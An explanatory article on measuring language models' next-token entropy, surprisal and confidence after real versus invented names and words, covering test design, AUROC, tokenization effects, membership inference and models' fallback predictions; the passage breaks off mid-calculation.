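# Next-token confidence on invented and unfamiliar terms as a test of what a language model has learned

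## What is measured, and how a test is set up

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every piece of text that might come next in a passage. Chat assistants produce their answers by repeating this step. The probabilities result from training on a very large body of writing, so they hold clues to what the model has learned. One test is to place a real name or word in a sentence, record the probabilities that follow it, and compare them with those that follow an invented term. If the model has learned something about the real term, the two sets of probabilities should differ.

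Suppose a model is given the unfinished sentence "Robert Lewandowski was born in the city of". Lewandowski is a famous Polish footballer born in Warsaw, and a model that has seen his name often in training should put most of its probability on "Warsaw". Now suppose the name is "Roman Lewandowicz", an invented name of the kind that *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) uses to test a family of Polish language models. The name is plainly Polish, so "Warsaw" may still be the model's best guess. But its probability should fall, possibly by a lot, because nothing in training links this man to one city, and Kraków and Gdańsk are now serious candidates.

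Researchers have run this test mostly on names of people and places. Far fewer studies use invented technical terms, such as a made-up enzyme or theorem, and results for people and places may not hold for technical terms.

### From text to a distribution

Before a model processes text, a tokenizer splits it into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. A common word is one token, but a rare word is split into several. The number of tokens in a name depends on the tokenizer. In Brzezinka's test of four sizes of the Bielik model, the athletes' names took 2 to 8 tokens in the two smaller models and 4 to 11 in the two larger ones.

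For the text so far, the model computes one number for each token in the vocabulary, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The exponential makes every value positive, and the division makes them sum to 1. Raising one token's logit by 1 multiplies its odds against any other token by about 2.7. The resulting list of probabilities, one per token, is the next-token distribution. Computing it takes a single run of the model, called a forward pass. To generate text, the software picks a token from the distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again, so every later distribution depends on the tokens the model has already produced.

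The meaning of a model's next-token probabilities depends on how the model was trained. A base model has learned only to predict text, so its probabilities estimate how a document would continue. If the prompt is "Who is Roman Lewandowicz?", it may well continue with another question, as a quiz sheet would. Post-training on instructions, preferences or rewards turns a base model into an assistant, whose probabilities reflect what an assistant would reply. Testers therefore tend to give a base model an unfinished sentence and an assistant a question. A difference between two models on the same invented name may also come from their post-training rather than from the name.

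### Measures of spread and surprise

Surprisal belongs to a single token, the one that actually came. If the model gave it probability p, its surprisal is

s = −log₂ p

measured in bits. A token with probability 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one with probability 1/1024 has 10 bits. Entropy belongs to the whole distribution and does not depend on which token comes. It is the average surprisal the model should expect by its own probabilities:

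H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability and highest when all tokens are equally likely. The maximum is the logarithm of the vocabulary size, which is 15 bits for a vocabulary of 32,768 tokens. Some authors use the natural logarithm, which gives entropy in nats; 1 bit is about 0.69 nats.

Two cruder measures are often enough. Top-token probability, which is what "confidence" means here, is the probability of the model's own favourite. The margin is the gap between the favourite and the runner-up. Suppose, with figures chosen only for the arithmetic, that the model spreads its probability over four cities, once for the footballer and once for the invented man:

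| Measure | 0.90, 0.05, 0.03, 0.02 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Top-token probability | 0.90 | 0.25 |
| Margin | 0.85 | 0 |
| Entropy | 0.62 bits | 2 bits |
| Surprisal if the first city comes | 0.15 bits | 2 bits |
| Surprisal if the last city comes | 5.64 bits | 2 bits |

The 0.62 is the sum 0.137 + 0.216 + 0.152 + 0.113, one term for each city.

In this example all the measures agree, but they can come apart. A model torn between two cities at 0.5 each has a margin of zero and an entropy of 1 bit. A model that gives one city 0.5 and fifty others 0.01 each has the same top-token probability, a comfortable margin of 0.49, and an entropy of 3.8 bits. Someone who reports only the margin would call this model the surer of the two. There is a general formula, Rényi entropy, that contains several of these measures as special cases:

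H_α = (1 / (1 − α)) · log₂ Σᵢ pᵢ^α

*How Well Does First-Token Entropy Approximate Word Entropy as a Psycholinguistic Predictor?* (Clark, Oh and Schuler, 2025) explains how α changes the measure. Setting α to 0 counts the possible outcomes regardless of their probability. As α approaches 1, the measure becomes ordinary entropy, and as α grows without limit, it becomes the surprisal of the most likely outcome. The choice of α therefore determines how much unlikely tokens count.

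For a sequence of tokens, perplexity is 2 raised to the mean surprisal in bits. Two tokens with probabilities 0.90 and 0.25 have a mean surprisal of 1.08 bits and a perplexity of 2.1, roughly as if the model had been choosing between two equally likely tokens each time. Length-normalised entropy also reduces an answer to one average. Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, object that such averages discard information. An average can hide a model's uncertainty about an invented name, because in a fluent sentence about Roman Lewandowicz most tokens are easy to predict from grammar and the birthplace may be the only uncertain one.

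Another score adds up the probability a model gives to tokens that only someone who knows the subject would expect. *Who's Harry Potter?* (2023), a study of how to make a model forget a set of books, measured familiarity with the books by averaging this total over 30 prompts. One prompt ends "looking forward to finally tell Professor", and a model that has learned the novels should favour "Dumbledore". The method works well for real terms, but an invented term has no such tokens because no continuation is correct. Entropy and confidence are preferable mainly because they can be calculated without a correct answer.

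These numbers describe the model's predictions, not the world. Toney-Wails and Wails (2025), in *Certain but not Probable?*, asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to flip a coin, and it answered "heads" ten times out of ten. With the plain prompt, the model's distribution had an entropy of about 0.0002 bits, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin. Low entropy means that the model strongly favours one continuation, which can happen for reasons other than knowing a fact.

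### Where to take the reading

A test can measure either the term itself or the model's predictions after it. For the term itself, the test records the surprisal of each token given the text before it, which measures how unexpected the string is. For what follows, it records the entropy or confidence of a later prediction, which comes closer to measuring whether the model has learned anything about the thing named. A made-up name built from ordinary first names and surnames can have low surprisal even though the model has learned nothing about the person that would help it predict the text that follows.

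A test must also specify which position "after the term" refers to. In the question "Who is Roman Lewandowicz?", the token right after the name is almost certainly a question mark, whoever the person is, so the distribution there is useless. The informative distribution comes at the end of the prompt, where the answer has to begin. For measurements of the model's internal state, Brzezinka compares the last token of the name (the "entity point") with the last token of the prompt (the "prompt point"). The groups separated slightly better at the entity point, but a rare string can disturb the internal state there simply because its fragments are rare, so Brzezinka takes all headline figures from the prompt point. The same concern is a reason to prefer the later position when measuring output probabilities.

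### Running a test

The test needs at least three groups of terms. Brzezinka used 42 well-known names, 42 obscure real ones and 42 invented ones in each of four domains (athletes, cities, writers and musicians), which makes 504 prompts per model. The obscure names are needed because famous and invented names differ in two ways. The model has learned about only the famous ones, and the invented ones may also look odd. Famous and obscure names are both real, so if the signal still appears when they are compared, odd spelling cannot be the whole explanation. Comparing obscure with invented names gives a rough upper limit on how much the oddness contributes, because the model has learned almost nothing about either group.

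The next step is to invent names, which have to follow the spelling and word formation of the language. They should also match the real names in token count, because token count alone can shift a model's internal statistics. Someone then has to check that the names refer to nothing, which is easy to get wrong because a plausible Polish name quite possibly belongs to somebody. Brzezinka replaced names that failed screening and published the replacement logs and a record of the web checks.

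The prompt must then stay the same for real and invented terms, or the test will measure the effect of the wording. Brzezinka asked about people with the Polish for "Who is X? Answer in one sentence." and changed the question to "What is X?" for cities. A classifier trained on people did worse on cities, but the drop disappeared when Brzezinka used the neutral "What do you know about X?" for both.

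The tester then runs the model once per prompt and saves the distribution at the chosen position, in full if possible. An assistant may well begin its reply to "Who is Robert Lewandowski?" by repeating the name. The first token is then equally predictable for the famous man and the invented one, so the entropy at that position doesn't distinguish them. Toney-Wails and Wails ended all their prompts with "Respond only with the result" to keep preliminary words from altering the probabilities. An unfinished sentence, like the one about the birthplace, also avoids the problem.

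The usual statistic for comparing the groups is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen invented term scores higher than a randomly chosen known one, with ties counting as half. Suppose three known names give entropies of 0.4, 0.9 and 1.6 bits, and three invented names give 1.2, 2.1 and 2.8. The invented name has the higher entropy in eight of the nine possible pairs, all except 1.2 against 1.6, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Because the AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, it is the same in bits and nats, and even a high value does not establish the entropy above which a name should be declared unknown.

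AUROC can also show how well the real and invented names were matched on token count. Brzezinka computed the AUROC that token count alone would achieve. For athletes it was 0.68 with one tokenizer and 0.61 with the other, so the matching was imperfect. For writers it was 0.50, or chance, with both. For cities it remained at 0.64 with the smaller models' tokenizer, because a few big Polish cities are single tokens there and no invented place name can be that short. To support a claim about familiarity, a confidence score has to achieve a higher AUROC than token count does. These figures are also uncertain because the samples are small. With 42 names in each group, the 95% interval around the 0.68 runs from 0.57 to 0.78.

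Picking the best of many measurements inflates the result further. Brzezinka measured at every layer of the model and reported the best result, which should therefore be compared with the best result that chance would produce. To estimate that, one shuffles the labels "known" and "invented" at random and repeats the entire search, thousands of times. In 95% of the shuffles, the best AUROC stayed below a threshold between 0.70 and 0.74, depending on the model and the method. An AUROC of 0.70 found by trying dozens of layers is therefore weak evidence. The same applies to a result found by trying dozens of prompts and keeping the best one.

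### Measures beyond the output distribution

Besides output probabilities, this research also examines activations, the intermediate numbers that a model computes layer by layer on the way from text to logits. The Bielik models have between 32 and 60 layers. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on activations from labelled examples to make a distinction, such as between known and invented names. Its score estimates how much of that distinction a weighted sum of activations can recover. The logit lens applies the model's final output step to an intermediate layer to show what the model would predict if it stopped there.

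Semantic entropy needs several sampled answers to the same question. A judge, often another language model, groups the answers that mean the same thing, and the score is the entropy over the groups. If Lewandowicz is a footballer in three of five answers, a skier in one and a boxer in one, the shares are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and the semantic entropy is 1.37 bits. The method is attractive because differences in wording don't affect the score, but it requires five generated answers plus the judge's work, whereas first-token entropy needs one forward pass.

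### Two ways to get entropy too low

Many commercial interfaces return only the most likely tokens at each position, typically 20, but calculating entropy requires the probabilities of all tokens. Toney-Wails and Wails use a common workaround, which is to assign the missing probability to one extra token called "other". They expect this to underestimate entropy slightly, but the error can be large for an invented name. For example, if the 20 visible tokens hold 0.6 of the probability and the other 0.4 is spread evenly over 400 tokens, the remainder contributes 0.53 bits when treated as a single token, instead of 3.99 bits. The loss equals the hidden probability multiplied by the entropy within the hidden part, so it is largest where the distribution is most spread out. Truncation can therefore shrink the gap between known and invented terms, and with 20 tokens plus "other" no distribution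 can score above 4.39 bits. The AUROC may be less affected than the entropies, because it depends only on their order, which truncation can preserve.

The other error comes from words that span several tokens. If a model assigns equal probability to four surnames, Kowalski, Kowalczyk, Kowalewski and Kowalik, and all four begin with the token "Kowal", the entropy over the first token is zero, but the entropy over the words is 2 bits. First-token entropy can never exceed word entropy, because it leaves out any uncertainty about the rest of the word.

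Clark and colleagues measured the gap with GPT-2, a small base model. To correct for it, they let the model generate a whole word, add up the surprisals of its tokens, repeat the process, and average the totals over all the sampled words. The estimate is correct on average and varies less with more samples. In ordinary English text, the shortfall of the first-token figure was relatively larger for nouns and adjectives than for prepositions. This matters for tests built on names and technical terms, because nearly all of them are nouns. Sampling also takes a lot of computation. Even with a very small model, 512 samples per word took about 30 seconds per sentence and about 350 gigabytes of memory.

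### Who can see the probabilities

Anyone who runs an open-weight model, whose parameters can be downloaded, can see the full probability distribution over next tokens at every position, including positions in the prompt. Users of commercial models see only the probabilities the provider chooses to return, usually as natural logarithms called "logprobs".

OpenAI now provides less access to log probabilities for its strongest models. OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023), a developer recipe that is now archived, describes an interface that returned the log probability of each output token and of up to five likely alternatives. OpenAI later raised that limit to 20. The option covers only output tokens, so it cannot give the surprisal of a name in the prompt. According to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026, does not support log probabilities.

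According to OpenAI's developer guide, *Using GPT-6*, the restriction depends on reasoning, the text that a model generates for itself before it answers. Developers have to remove the log-probability parameters from a request unless they have set the reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol lack that setting. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna have it, which suggests that these three still return log probabilities with reasoning switched off. But the documentation of AI SDK, a third-party programming library, lists log probabilities as unsupported for GPT-6 and all later models, and the library removes the parameter from requests. A trial request would show whether a given model returns log probabilities. When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November 2026, its announcement did not mention them. For Google's models, the documentation of LangChain, another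 third-party library, describes a parameter that returns between 1 and 20 top candidates at each step.

These limits affect which models can be tested. Villani and colleagues, for example, used open models of at most 13 billion parameters, along with GPT-4.1, its smaller versions and GPT-4o-mini, all well behind the strongest models of late 2026. Outsiders cannot run even the simplest version of the test on GPT-6 Astra. Even if OpenAI released the token probabilities, much of the answer from a model that reasons first would be determined before the first visible token, so the entropy at that token would no longer show how the model responded to the name alone.

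## How surprised the model is by the word itself

A model that reads a sentence about Roman Lewandowicz assigns a probability to his name before it predicts anything about him. That probability could already reflect familiarity, because a name that appeared often in training should have lower surprisal than an invented one. But surprisal also depends on the name's spelling, how the tokenizer splits it, and the rest of the sentence, and any of these can outweigh familiarity.

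### Adding up the pieces

Suppose a tokenizer splits a word w into pieces t₁ to tₙ. The model gives each piece a probability based on the context c and on the pieces before it. The probability of the word is the product:

P(w | c) = P(t₁ | c) · P(t₂ | c, t₁) · … · P(tₙ | c, t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

Surprisal is a logarithm, so the surprisals of the pieces add up to the surprisal of the word.

Tokenizers usually split invented words into more pieces than real ones. Most tokenizers build their vocabulary by merging the character sequences that occur most often in a sample of text, so a string that nobody has written never gets a token of its own. *Pseudowords as probes* (Chen, Loca and colleagues, 2026) gives examples from OpenAI's GPT-4o using Italian pseudowords, which are strings that follow the language's spelling rules but have no meaning. The tokenizer splits "mesetta" into "mes" and "etta", and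 "etta" is an Italian diminutive ending. It splits "silargloipe" into "sil", "arg", "lo" and "ipe", none of which has a meaning in Italian.

This fragmentation may also keep the model from using any hints in the spelling. Chen and colleagues asked five models which of two pseudowords was closer in meaning to a real Italian word. The models agreed with human participants in 49% to 59% of cases, where chance is 50%. A much simpler program that uses all the overlapping letter sequences in a string reached 66%. The experiment recorded answers, not probabilities, and tokenization is only one of the explanations Chen and colleagues suggest.

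Each extra piece multiplies a word's probability by a number no greater than 1, so words with many pieces tend to come out as less likely. A common remedy is to divide the total surprisal by the number of pieces. This makes strings of different lengths comparable, but it can favor words with many pieces, because the later pieces are often easy to predict from the earlier ones. Suppose a real word is a single piece with a surprisal of 12 bits, and a non-word has three pieces with surprisals of 10, 4 and 2 bits. The non-word has the higher total, 16 bits, but its average is only 5.3 bits per piece, so it looks far more familiar than the real word. If the two strings have the same number of letters, dividing by letters is safer, because it keeps the totals in the same order.

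A fair score for a word must include the probability that the word ends where it does, as well as the probabilities of its letters. *Are word boundaries useful for unsupervised language learning?* (2022) found that models distinguish long words from non-words more accurately than short ones, and gives "tup" as an example. Text that begins with "tup" may still become "tuple" or "tupperware", whereas "rhanoceros" goes wrong after three letters. Multiplying the probabilities of the letters in "tup" gives the probability of all text that begins that way, including these longer words.

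### Real words against matched non-words

The most direct test of whether surprisal reflects word knowledge pairs a real word with a non-word that resembles it, and the model scores a point if it gives the real word the higher probability. Nguyen, de Seyssel and colleagues (2020), in *The Zero Resource Speech Benchmark 2021*, built a large version called sWUGGY for models that learn from recorded speech. It has 20,000 test pairs like "brick" and "blick". For each real word, a generator proposed several non-words with a similar syllable structure. Nguyen and colleagues chose among these so that the frequencies of single sounds and of sound pairs would favour the real word only about half the time. When they balanced the whole set at once, frequent words and short words still had an advantage, so they repeated the balancing within groups of similar frequency and length.

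Their speech models scored between 66% and 76%. A model trained on phonetic transcriptions reached 97.7%, and RoBERTa, a large model trained on written text, reached 96.3%. The phonetic model's score is good evidence that it stored words, because simple sound statistics could not have produced that score. RoBERTa's score is harder to interpret because the balancing covered sounds but not the number of tokens per word, so the tokenizer may have contributed to it.

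Nguyen and colleagues also prepared 20,000 pairs whose real words never occur in the training recordings. A model that does well on these pairs must be using something other than previous exposure to the word, such as its resemblance to known words. Researchers still use both sets. *GSLM2* (2026), a study of speech models, reports the average accuracy over the two. This average is a reasonable general measure of vocabulary, but it doesn't show how accuracy differs between words that appeared in training and words that did not.

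A stricter control uses pairs in which the non-word sounds more regular than the real word. *Prosodic Structure as a Critical Component in Phonemic Language Modelling* (2026) includes such "Inverted" pairs in a test of small models. A model that relies only on regular sound patterns will choose the non-word and score at or below chance, so a score above chance requires knowledge of the particular word.

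Bunzeck and Zarrieß (2025), in *Subword models struggle with word learning, but surprisal hides it*, asked how much a model's success depends on the surrounding sentence. They took 1,000 common and 1,000 rare English words and generated matching non-words, such as "monding" for "sending". They compared the surprisals of the words and non-words in three settings: after only a space, in a film or television subtitle that originally contained the real word, and at the same position in a subtitle that did not. Some of their models used subword tokens and others used single characters. The table gives accuracy on common words, then on rare ones.

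| Model | Space only | Original sentence | Unrelated sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, subword, 1 billion parameters | 87.5%, 83.2% | 97.7%, 97.9% | 76.6%, 83.8% |
| Llama, subword, 30 million | 83.6%, 68.6% | 92.7%, 81.1% | 83.7%, 76.1% |
| Llama, character, 22 million | 99.0%, 93.3% | 99.8%, 94.7% | 99.0%, 92.5% |

In the original sentence, Pythia gives the real word a higher probability than the non-word in nearly all pairs. Without the sentence, it gives the non-word the higher probability in about one pair in eight, even though the real words are common. Bunzeck and Zarrieß conclude that surprisal in context hides poor word learning, because a model can succeed by predicting what fits the sentence. Pythia's results in unrelated sentences support this conclusion, because it does worse there on common words than on rare ones. Bunzeck and Zarrieß suggest that its predictions tie common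 words strongly to particular contexts, so a real word in the wrong place can be less likely than a made-up one.

The gap between subword and character models is less certain, because the scores are averages over pieces. The word and non-word in each pair have the same number of characters, so averaging doesn't affect the comparison in a character model. Subword models tend to split the non-word into more pieces than the word, and the average can then favour the non-word, as in the example of 5.3 bits against 12. Two results suggest this happened. A subword version of GPT-2 scored 35.6% on common words, below the roughly 50% expected from a model that had learned nothing about words. Subword models also preferred the non-words early in training, as expected from averaging if they had so far learned only which tokens are frequent. Repeating the test with summed surprisals would show how much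 of the gap remains.

Bunzeck and Zarrieß illustrate their task with "doggie" as the real word and "moggie" as the non-word. "Moggie" is an informal British word for a cat, so even specialists can choose a non-word that is actually a word.

### Words newer than the training data

Neologisms, or newly coined words, offer a more natural test because they are real words that a model may have seen rarely or not at all. In *NEO-BENCH*, Zheng, Ritter and Xu (2024) collected 2,505 English neologisms that became popular around 2020 to 2023. They filled the gap in each of 422 passages with the neologism, an older word that also fitted, and each of 5,000 common words, then ranked the versions from lowest to highest perplexity. Averaged over nine open models, the neologism ranked 463rd and the older word 45th. Models with more recent training data ranked the neologisms higher and also defined them better,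 so between models, lower surprisal did go with better knowledge of the words.

The relation reversed when Zheng and colleagues compared three types of word: words for new concepts ("long covid"), blends of existing parts ("doomscrolling") and old words with a new sense ("ice" for a petrol car that occupies an electric car's charging spot). The words for new concepts broke into the shortest pieces, 2.4 characters per token on average, and had the highest perplexity, yet the models gave 8.8% more correct definitions for them than for the rest. Old words with a new sense had the lowest perplexity and the fewest correct definitions. The string "ice" is easy to predict because it is common in training data, but there it mostly means frozen water. One model made a similar error with "angel shot", a coded request for help from a bartender, which it defined as a cocktail of whiskey and cream.

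The English result on definitions may not hold in general. *CNeo-Bench* (Zhao, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 4,759 Chinese neologisms, and 16 of them showed the reverse pattern, with higher accuracy on old words with a new sense than on newly formed words. However, the English and Chinese categories do not match exactly. The Chinese test also did not measure probabilities, so it cannot show whether surprisal and knowledge diverge in Chinese too. Recent models still cannot define many of these words. The best, Kimi-K2.5 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, defined 67.7% correctly, and GPT-5.1 defined 50.9%. They scored 81.9% and 75.7% on a second set of tasks, most of them multiple choice, so a model that cannot define a word may still have learned something about it.

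### Was the text in the training data?

Copyright holders and benchmark builders want to use surprisal to infer whether a model has trained on a particular text. Security researchers call this membership inference. In the simplest version, the tester computes the text's perplexity and labels the text "seen" if the perplexity is below some threshold.

*Adaptive Pre-training Data Detection for Large Language Models via Surprising Tokens* (Zhang and Wu, 2024) proposes looking only at positions with a surprising token, where the model's distribution has low entropy but the token that actually comes next has low probability. In the example of the four cities, the least likely city is a surprising token if it comes next when the model gives the first city 0.90, but no city is surprising when all four are equally likely.

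The method keeps the positions whose entropy Eᵢ is below a threshold ε and whose log probability Lᵢ is in the lowest k per cent of the text. The score is the mean log probability over this set S:

score = (1 / |S|) · Σ Lᵢ, for i in S

Zhang and Wu expect a higher score for text the model was trained on, because training should have raised the probability of even the tokens that would otherwise be unlikely.

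The same idea applies within an invented name such as Lewandowicz. After "Lewandow", a model may put nearly all its probability on "ski", which would make "icz" a surprising token. That surprise would show that a more common surname starts the same way, not that nobody is called Lewandowicz.

On short Wikipedia passages, the score separated seen from unseen text with an AUROC of 0.87 for LLaMA-13B, an open model from Meta, while the best rival method reached 0.68. The advantage was much smaller elsewhere. For Pythia-12B on the same passages, the AUROCs were 0.70 and 0.68, and on general web pages the method never exceeded 0.58 with any of the four models tested. Zhang and Wu also searched 200 combinations of ε and k and reported the best, which inflates the results. On passages from the middle of books, with OLMo-7B, the full method had an AUROC of 0.65, but this could drop to 0.52 when they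 selected positions by low entropy alone.

The way they obtained unseen text is a more serious problem. Their unseen Wikipedia passages describe events after a cutoff date, and their unseen books were added to Project Gutenberg after the model's training data had been collected. The seen and unseen texts therefore also differ in period and subject. In *Does Data Contamination Detection Work (Well) for LLMs?*, Fu, Uzuner and colleagues (2024) removed most of this difference by drawing both groups from the same dataset, usually 1,000 passages from the part used for training and 1,000 from the part held back. One assumption they tested was that a model's predictions have lower entropy on text it has seen.

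The assumption failed for text from pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. On the four datasets that Fu and colleagues present as representative, entropy gave an AUROC between 0.47 and 0.53, and perplexity did no better. The assumption sometimes held for text from fine-tuning, the later training on a smaller and more specialised collection. On one medical dataset entropy reached 0.93 and perplexity 0.99, but entropy stayed at about 0.55 on two other fine-tuning datasets. Fu and colleagues suspect that the size of pretraining explains the difference. A passage that appears once or twice in Pythia's 825 gibibytes of training text barely changes the model's predictions for that passage, although it helps the model learn what such passages are like.

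They also showed that a difference in subject can easily be mistaken for a difference in exposure. Pythia's average perplexity was 13.2 on YouTube subtitles from its training data and 8.0 on scientific papers it had never seen. A threshold between the two would label the papers as seen and the subtitles as unseen. Other researchers have tried to correct for this by comparing each text with a slightly altered copy, such as one with some words replaced by synonyms. According to Fu and colleagues' review of 50 papers, this also fails, partly because the replacement words may be rarer than the originals.

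These negative results concern single passages, whereas a famous name may occur in thousands of documents. The studies in the same review found that models reproduce text word for word only after repeated exposure. Low surprisal may therefore reflect frequent exposure to a name, but it is poor evidence that an obscure name appeared once or twice in the training data.

### Likely but unseen, unlikely but known

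Even when measured over a whole name, surprisal can be a poor guide to whether the model is familiar with it. An invented name can have low surprisal because its parts are common, and a famous name can have high surprisal in a context where it is unexpected. For example, "Lewandowski" should have low surprisal after "the Polish striker Robert" and high surprisal in a recipe after "add two spoonfuls of", though the model has learned the same amount about him in both cases.

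Testers can still use a name's surprisal to choose fairer comparisons. They can measure the total surprisal of every name in the same neutral sentence, then pair obscure real names with invented ones of similar surprisal. If the model's later predictions still differ within these pairs, the ease of predicting the name itself is unlikely to be the reason. Matching works less well for famous names, because those with a surprisal as high as an invented name's tend to be oddly spelled and may not represent famous names in general.

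## Why predictions after an unknown term spread out, and when they do not

The case for expecting a flatter distribution after an invented term has four steps:

1. Training stores facts about a known term in the model's parameters.
2. Those facts raise the probability of particular continuations.
3. The model has no stored facts about an invented term.
4. So no continuation stands out after the invented term, and the distribution there is flatter.

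The first three steps are roughly right, though the second depends heavily on the prompt. The conclusion needs a further assumption about what a model predicts when it has no facts to use. The model may spread its probability over many answers or put nearly all of it on one stock answer.

### Stored facts and the prompts that draw on them

One way to show that a model has stored a fact is to contradict that fact in the prompt. *Context Copying Modulation* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2025) used prompts such as "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of". A model that completes this with "France" must be using something from training, because the prompt favours "Italy". In a similar test, Phi-1.5, a small model from Microsoft, completed a sentence about Kentucky's official language with "English", although the previous sentence gave the language as Japanese.

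A stored fact affects the next token only if the prompt makes that fact relevant. *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues, 2024) compares the prompts "Vänern is the largest lake in" and "Vänern is". Only one country fits the longer prompt, so a model that has learned about the lake should be nearly certain. The shorter prompt can continue in many ways, and knowing more about Vänern would not reduce them to one.

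Knowledge can even widen a distribution. A model that has learned only one of a person's three professions may put all its probability on that one, whereas a better-informed model may divide it among the three. *What Is a Clarification?* (2026) found a similar pattern with ambiguous questions, where larger and more capable models tended to produce more of the valid answers. Having several valid answers also makes uncertainty scores harder to interpret. In *Why Don't You Know?* (2026), correct answers to such questions had higher uncertainty scores than correct answers to single-answer questions, and their scores overlapped more with those of wrong answers.

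### What training determines for a new name

Training lowers a model's average surprisal on its training texts, and this determines the right probabilities only for contexts that occur in those texts. No training text contains "Roman Lewandowicz was born in the city of", so one could object that the model might make any prediction after it, including a confident one.

The blog post *What does a language model model?* conjectures that predictions spread out on bizarre contexts because the logits there stay small. On familiar contexts, training pushes the logit of the token that came next far up and the other logits far down. Training does not constrain the logits on bizarre contexts, and the usual training method tends not to change what it has no reason to change. If all the logits are close together, softmax gives nearly equal probabilities. The post does not work out the mathematics.

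Experiments on simpler networks support the idea that predictions spread out on unfamiliar inputs. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) trained networks on eight datasets and tested them on inputs increasingly unlike the training data, such as rotated digits and noisy photographs. The predictions moved towards the single prediction that would minimise the training loss if the network ignored its input. For a classifier, this is the overall frequency of each label, a distribution that usually has high entropy. In the networks they examined, unfamiliar inputs produced weaker signals in the later layers, so the network's constant terms increasingly determined the output. But seven of the eight datasets contained images, and the pattern failed in some cases, including on inputs designed to fool the network.

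An invented name in an ordinary sentence is also much less strange than a rotated digit. The model has seen thousands of sentences about birthplaces, many of them about people whose names it met only once or twice. This gives a stronger reason to expect a spread. Suppose the model can't tell a group of rare names apart, and that the people in it come from city i with frequency pᵢ. If the model gives city i the probability qᵢ for every name in the group, its average surprisal is

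Σᵢ pᵢ log₂(1/qᵢ) = H(p) + D(p‖q)

Here D(p‖q) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far q is from p. It is zero when the two are equal and positive otherwise, so the best prediction is q = p. Suppose 40% of the group come from Warsaw and 20% each from Kraków, Gdańsk and Poznań. A model that predicts these frequencies has an average surprisal of 1.92 bits, while one that gives Warsaw 0.97 and the other cities 0.01 each averages 4.00 bits. Training therefore penalises overconfidence about rare names, and the model will also avoid overconfidence about an invented name if it treats that name as another rare one.

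A model may not treat an invented name as unknown if it resembles a famous one. "Lewandowicz", for example, shares most of its letters, and perhaps its first tokens, with "Lewandowski". If the two names lead to similar internal states, the model may predict the famous footballer's birthplace with high confidence. This is a reason to invent names that don't closely resemble any famous name.

### Falling back on the typical answer

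The same calculation shows that predictions after an unknown term need not be flat. The best prediction for a group of unrecognised names has the same entropy as the group's answers, H(p), so if nearly all the answers are the same, the best prediction is nearly certain.

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) tested this directly in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* by changing the typical answer. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions with answers A to D, and counted a question as unfamiliar if the original model gave the correct answer a low probability. In one version of the training data, the correct answers to unfamiliar questions were spread evenly over the four letters. In another, half were B and half were C. The answers to familiar questions were spread evenly in both.

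On familiar test questions, both models favoured the correct letter. As the questions became less familiar, one model's predictions approached 25% for each letter (2 bits of entropy), and the other's approached 50% B and 50% C (1 bit). The two models had the same original knowledge, so the difference in entropy came from their fallback predictions, not from how much they had learned about the questions.

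The fallback can also have almost no entropy. When Kang and colleagues trained a model to answer unfamiliar trivia questions with "I don't know", it gave that reply more often as the test questions became less familiar. A model trained with the same number of "I don't know" labels, assigned at random, showed no such trend. Rewards had a similar effect. With 2 points for a correct answer and −3 for a wrong one, a random guess among four letters scores −1.75 on average. Models learned to guess when abstaining scored −3 and to abstain when it scored 0. A model that always abstains on invented names has very low first-token entropy for names it has learned nothing about.

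These experiments used hard questions rather than invented terms. The blog post *Mapping the semantic void* comes closer to testing a word with no meaning. GPT-J, an open base model, represents each of its 50,257 tokens as a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions, and most points in that space belong to no token. *Mapping the semantic void* inserted such points into the prompt "A typical definition of '…' is" and had GPT-J complete it. The same definitions kept recurring. At the average position of all tokens, GPT-J produced "a person who is not a member of a group". Further out, its definitions often involved small round objects and holes.

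The follow-up post *What's up with all the non-Mormons?* extended the experiment to fifteen more open base models and found many of the same definitions. Several models also defined an empty pair of quotation marks as a person who does or doesn't belong to some group. That prompt contains only ordinary tokens, so the artificial points can't be the whole explanation.

The fallback depends heavily on the wording around the missing word, as one would expect if the model predicts how such sentences usually continue. When the experimenter changed the opening to "According to the dictionary", the points closest to the average gave "to be" or "to become" about 90% of the time. Neither post reports entropies. A definition that ranks first every time may still have a low probability, so these experiments identify the fallback but don't measure the model's confidence in it.

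Other studies do report confident errors. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) found that entropy tended to be lower for wrong answers than for correct ones on questions about citations. A plausible reason is that citations follow a rigid format, which makes even a fabricated one easy to predict. *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) describes small models that gave wrong answers with a probability above 0.999 for each token. In one of its examples, however, a model with 0.5 billion parameters chose "D" with an entropy of 0.000 bits, yet five samples gave D, A, B, D and C. Samples from such a concentrated distribution would almost certainly all be "D", so the two measurements probably used different settings.

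### Clues in the form of a name

Even if the model has learned nothing about Roman Lewandowicz, it has learned a lot about Polish names. The ending "-wicz" suggests a nationality, "Roman" suggests a man, and both could affect predictions about his language or birthplace. Similarly, an invented enzyme name ending in "kinase" should make words about phosphate groups likely, because real kinases transfer phosphate groups.

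This can reverse the order of the entropies. Take a known term with three equally good continuations, each with probability 1/3. Its entropy is log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. Now take an invented Polish-sounding name in a sentence about nationality, and suppose the model gives "Polish" 0.95 and one other nationality 0.05. The entropy is

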